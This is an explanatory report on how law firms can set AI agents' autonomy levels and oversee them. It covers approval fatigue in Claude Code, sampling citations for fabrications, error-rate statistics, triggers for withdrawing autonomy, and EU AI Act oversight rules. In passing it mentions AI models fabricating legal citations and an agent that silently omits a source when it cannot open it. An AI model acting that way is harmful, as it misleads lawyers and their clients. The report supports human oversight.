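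Fan points out that AI companies' records cover millions of conversations but don't show whether users become more capable, while the experiments that do measure this are small and short. She proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to the results of tests they later take without AI. She also proposes randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback on the user's own attempt.

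Several large law firms could run a version of this with new associates. For two years, some would draft first and use AI afterwards, while others would start from AI drafts. Both groups would then review unfamiliar memos containing realistic errors, first without AI and then with it, since future supervisors will have AI to help them. If Cline is right, the associates who started from AI drafts should miss more errors, especially omissions and subtle misreadings of cases. If they do just as well, the fear of lost training is probably exaggerated. To test Martin's alternative, a third group would train mainly by checking AI drafts, with a partner giving feedback on every error they missed.

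Hiring needs a separate test, because even good training won't help graduates whom nobody hires. Researchers could compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it late, tracking how many graduates they hire and how many associates they promote. If early adopters cut graduate hiring more and instead hired lawyers whom other firms had trained, that would be much better evidence of free-riding than the national totals.

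## Deciding how much autonomy to grant and how to oversee it

It will take years to learn how AI affects the training of lawyers, but firms are deciding now what to let it do, and calling it a tool or a junior professional doesn't help them much. The litigator needs to choose how much autonomy to give it for each task and oversee the work accordingly. She may be happy for an agent to search for cases alone but not to send an email. She may want to read every word of a brief but only a sample of contract summaries.

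### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to sort their agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, it adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) and requires stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's remaining role. Their example is a report on the economic effects of AI, but the levels also fit the litigator's tasks.

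| Level and user's role | Who does what | A task for the litigator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request | Deciding what to argue, and filing the brief |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can edit the agent's work or take over | Drafting the brief |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | Researching the memo |
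| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Sorting the client's documents, with approval before it moves any |
| 5. Observer | The agent decides everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | Watching the court's docket and alerting her to new filings |

The tool view fits the first level well, and the junior view fits the third. A lawyer could work at both levels in one afternoon with the same model, and she would still be responsible for the brief.

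The levels differ most when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent finds a promising case but cannot open it because the firm does not subscribe to the database it is in. At level 2, the agent tells the lawyer, and she decides whether to get the case elsewhere. At level 4, it may continue without the case, so the memo could lack the best precedent without anyone having decided to leave it out.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as something developers choose separately from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or safely let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. A firm can therefore reduce risk by asking for more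 check-ins or by removing tools, and removing tools may take less of a lawyer's time.

The names of the levels can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with one by Morris and colleagues. On the Morris scale, "consultant" is the AI's role, and the AI acts only when a person calls on it. On the Feng scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A firm that allows "consultant-level" AI for client work could be permitting either, so its policy should describe who plans, who can intervene and which steps need approval.

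A higher autonomy level is also not always more dangerous. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something harmful is about as risky as one that needs none. Level 4 is safer than level 5 only if the person approving pays attention.

### How much autonomy people grant

The best data on this come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

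Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an agent that runs for longer gives them more time to interrupt it. People who came to distrust the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

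Long unattended runs were still rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% lasted more than about 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes a few months earlier. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. That suggests the staff were not giving up quality for convenience, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

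Lawyers should be cautious about following the programmers. Almost half of the agent actions in a wider sample of Anthropic's customers were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Lawyers may therefore give an agent more autonomy only because they have failed to find its mistakes, which programmers would usually have seen before doing so.

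Asking for approval too often can also make approval a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of requests to approve a single action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless. But the company also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

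Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them poorly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Even so, the decline within sessions fits what psychologists have found about rare errors. A lawyer who clicks "approve" on every database search will probably stop reading the requests too.

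People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposed for whole tasks. Plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands do, but a plan also gives the reviewer something substantial to judge, and she has to judge it only once. This is a good reason for a firm to have few approval points and to put them where a lawyer's opinion could change the result.

Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require human approval of every action, and the experiment supports that advice. But this is not a reason for lawyers to stop checking every citation. A litigator can find out whether a case supports her argument by reading it, but not by approving an agent's request to open it.

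### Setting up an assignment

The litigator first chooses which tasks to delegate. She can use the cost test to see whether delegation is likely to save anything, then ask how soon someone would notice an error, whether anyone could undo it, and whom it would harm. Liu and colleagues' survey of legal agents classifies research separately from litigation tasks such as predicting outcomes and drafting motions. Her motion to dismiss likewise involves several tasks, and she can give each a different level of autonomy.

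Feng and colleagues propose a way to test which level of autonomy an agent can handle. A firm could take 30 research questions it already knows the answers to, from closed matters, and let the agent answer them alone. If too many answers were wrong, the firm would repeat the test with a lawyer approving key steps, then with a lawyer giving advice when asked, and so on until the results were good enough. The test would show the least help the agent needs to succeed, but not whether a busy partner would give that much help in everyday work, so the firm should leave some margin when choosing a level.

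The firm must next decide what the agent can access. For the memo, it needs to search a legal database, read the relevant part of the client's file and save drafts in one folder. It does not need to send email, delete documents or submit anything to a court. The firm should enforce these limits through the software's permissions and not only through instructions, because instructions might not have stopped the model in the AI Security Institute's replays. Feng and colleagues also warn that agents at level 4 often store their users' passwords, which thieves could steal. If the litigator keeps the password for the court's filing system to herself, neither the agent, by mistake, nor an intruder who takes control of it can use that password.

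Instructions to the model should cover when to check back as well as what to produce. In Anthropic's data, users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), some of which they could presumably have given at the start. When the agent stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The litigator could tell the agent to stop if the leading cases conflict or if it finds no authority from her jurisdiction.

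She should not rely on the AI to follow that instruction, because models often choose a wrong answer when none is right. A safer instruction is to list every legal point in the memo beside the passage that supports it, and to leave the space blank where the AI finds none. Blanks are easy to see, and if a difficult memo has none, she has reason to look harder at the weakest passages.

The lawyer then decides where the agent must wait for her approval. One sensible point is after it has planned the research, because a mistake in the plan wastes the work that follows. The others are before irreversible steps, such as serving a document or writing to the other side. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 steps would reach about four such points, few enough for a lawyer to consider each one carefully. The share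 will be higher for an agent whose job is to send letters.

Some programmers give agents more autonomy on their own code than on work that affects other people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets agents run on all his own code, often in three or four sessions at once. When an agent reviews other people's code for him, he checks each review himself, because a foolish comment to another team is harder to take back than a mistake that stays with him until he fixes it.

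### How many citations to check

Someone has to check the draft against its sources, which for a brief means opening each case and reading the relevant passage. A lawyer short of time may be tempted to check a few citations and trust the rest if those are sound. Whether this works depends on how many of the citations are bad.

Feldman's brief in the *Flycatcher* case had 60 citations, of which 14 were false. If he had checked five at random, the chance that all five were genuine would have been

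46/60 × 45/59 × 44/58 × 43/57 × 42/56 ≈ 25%.

He would therefore have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one false case and realising that something was badly wrong. If only one of the 60 had been false, the same check would have had a 5 in 60 chance of finding it, or about 8%. The table also includes a brief with four false citations, roughly the number implied by GPT-5.1's error rate in the experiment with ChatGPT's default models.

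| Citations checked at random, out of 60 | Chance of finding at least one if 14 are false | If 4 are false | If 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 53% | 17% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 81% | 33% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Checking a small sample of citations is therefore a good way to detect a disastrous draft, but it can't reliably show that a decent one is free of errors. As models improve, briefs move from the left of the table to the right, and spot checks become less useful for finding the remaining false citations. If only one of the 60 citations were false, the litigator would have to check 57 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so she might as well check them all.

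These figures hold only if she picks the citations at random and recognises a bad one when she sees it. If she picks cases she already knows, she is less likely to find any invented ones.

If she finds one false citation in a sample, she should check every citation or discard the draft. A draft with one fabrication probably has more, and correcting only the one she found would leave any others in the brief she files.

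### How much a clean record is worth

When a firm delegates the same kind of work repeatedly, it helps to know how often the agent makes serious errors. If the true rate is *p* and the firm has carefully checked *n* tasks, the chance of finding no serious errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5% is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

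After 100 tasks without a serious error, a firm can be fairly confident that the rate of serious errors is below 3%, and after 300, that it is below 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the record doesn't establish that. If the firm delegates 5,000 contract summaries after 300 without a serious error, up to about 50 could still be seriously wrong.

The calculation assumes that the checked tasks are independent and representative of the later ones. A hundred leases from one landlord's template are closer to one test than to a hundred. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every serious error. If she catches only half, as many reviewers in the experiments did, the limit doubles, so 100 apparently clean tasks are consistent with an error rate of 6%.

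The 3/*n* limit also holds only for the version of the model and the kind of work that the firm checked. Feng and colleagues build this into their proposal for "autonomy certificates", which an outside body would issue to set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, tools or working environment could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it, though minor changes might need only a quick review.

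A firm can save the tasks it has already checked, along with the right answers, and run them again when it decides whether to renew the AI's autonomy for a new version. Comparing the new results with the saved answers takes far less time than checking a hundred new tasks. The firm should still add some new tasks, in case it has tuned its instructions to the old set.

### When to check everything

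Checking a sample of the work shows a firm how reliable a process is, but it leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. Sampling is therefore enough only where the firm can tolerate a few undiscovered mistakes. It works best for large batches of similar work where mistakes have modest consequences, such as first-pass summaries of routine contracts or document sorting. The current model should have a clean record on that kind of work, and the firm should be able to go back over the whole batch if the sample turns up a problem.

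A lawyer needs to check every authority in a court filing, because courts expect it and one fabricated case can ruin the brief. Full checking is also right for anything irreversible that could seriously harm a client, and for any type of work in which the agent has no track record yet. When the main danger is that the agent misses something, as in a search for clauses in a data room, the lawyer also needs a second search.

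Many assignments need both targeted review and random sampling. In a batch of 1,000 contracts, the litigator's firm could read the 30 most valuable in full and take a random sample of the rest. It needs the random sample because lawyers can be wrong about where the risks are. If the firm sampled only work that the agent flagged as doubtful, it would learn little about the work the agent was confident in.

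Sampling should continue after the agent has earned more autonomy, mainly to detect any decline in its work. If the firm checks 10 of 200 summaries each month and an update raises the error rate to 10%, the firm has about a two-in-three chance of seeing an error in the first month. If the rate rises only to 2%, the chance is less than one in five. A monthly sample of this size is a reasonable way to detect a large decline, but the firm could miss a small one for a long time.

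### Sign-off, records and withdrawal

The person who signs the work needs to be able to find errors in it and stop it if she does. VinciWorks' *Is SRA’s AI warning a wake-up call for UK law firms?* interprets the English regulator's August notice as requiring a reviewer with expertise, time and authority. Time is the easiest to measure. Checking 60 citations takes five hours if it takes five minutes to open each case and read the passage. A litigator who receives the draft at four o'clock for filing at midnight then has three hours for everything else, and she may well skip some of the cases. The firm should reserve the reviewing time when it assigns the work, before it knows how good the draft looks.

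Authority matters most for junior reviewers. The associate in the Kansas patent case would have had to challenge a much more senior lawyer's research. Firms could let any reviewer hold back a document until someone has resolved her objection, and name a partner she can take it to.

The record of an assignment should let someone else reconstruct what happened. It would include the model and its version, the brief, the sources the agent opened, the final draft, the name of whoever checked each citation, and the errors the reviewer found. Firms often correct errors without recording them, but without a count they cannot calculate an error rate and have no basis for granting more or less autonomy.

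A firm should decide in advance what will make it withdraw autonomy, because people who depend on an agent will find reasons to excuse its mistakes. In Claude Code, for example, an automated check blocks actions that look risky, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking its user for approval. A law firm could go back to fully checking a type of task if the agent even once fabricates a legal authority or sends a message without permission.

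The arithmetic supports a strong response to a single serious error. One error in 100 checked tasks raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to about 4.7%, and the firm would need about 470 checked tasks with no further error, rather than 300, to bring that limit below 1%. The cause of the error matters even more than the number of errors. If the agent misread one unusual clause, the firm may only need to keep such clauses away from it. If it was using an outdated template, every document it produced since the law changed may be wrong, including those nobody checked.

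A firm can withdraw some of an agent's autonomy and still use it. The firm could move the agent from level 4 to level 3, remove its access to email, or keep using it for research but not for drafting. Smaller steps are easier to take, so managers may take them sooner.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these steps for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

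Organisations that use such systems also have duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and notify the supplier and the authorities.

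These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists by area, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

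The listed areas include the administration of justice, but in that area the Act concerns judges, not lawyers. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used by lawyers because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the Act? |
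|---|---|
| A judge's system suggests how the law applies to the facts of a case | Yes |
| A court's system drafts decisions in small claims | Yes |
| A court's system transcribes hearings | No |
| The litigator's agent researches and drafts a brief | No, on the draft guidelines |
| Her firm's system filters job applicants | Yes |
| An insurer's system prices life or health cover | Yes |
| An AI system is itself a medical device | It can be, from August 2028 |

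Ordinary audit work and programming are not among the listed areas either. The guidelines are not binding, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission presented the draft in May 2026 without a timetable for adopting it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so a court cannot avoid the rules by having a judge review every draft.

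Article 14 fits well with the idea of degrees of autonomy, because it ties oversight to how autonomous the system is rather than to whether it is a tool or a colleague. Level 5 would be hard to reconcile with the article for most high-risk uses, because an observer with an off-switch can stop the system, as the article requires, but cannot reverse a decision that has already taken effect.

The Act does less to ensure that someone will notice an error. It asks developers to help people stay aware of automation bias, yet training did not stop the physicians in Pakistan from following bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on developers neglects how design and context cause automation bias. A reviewer's workload is part of that context, and Article 26 does not mention time for review, unless "support" includes it.

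Article 14 also doesn't specify how much of a system's output people should check, with one exception. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, apart from some uses in policing and border control. A judge who uses a high-risk system to find precedents will have a right to an explanation of its limits and a way to switch it off, but she will have to decide for herself whether to read the cases it finds before citing them in a judgment.
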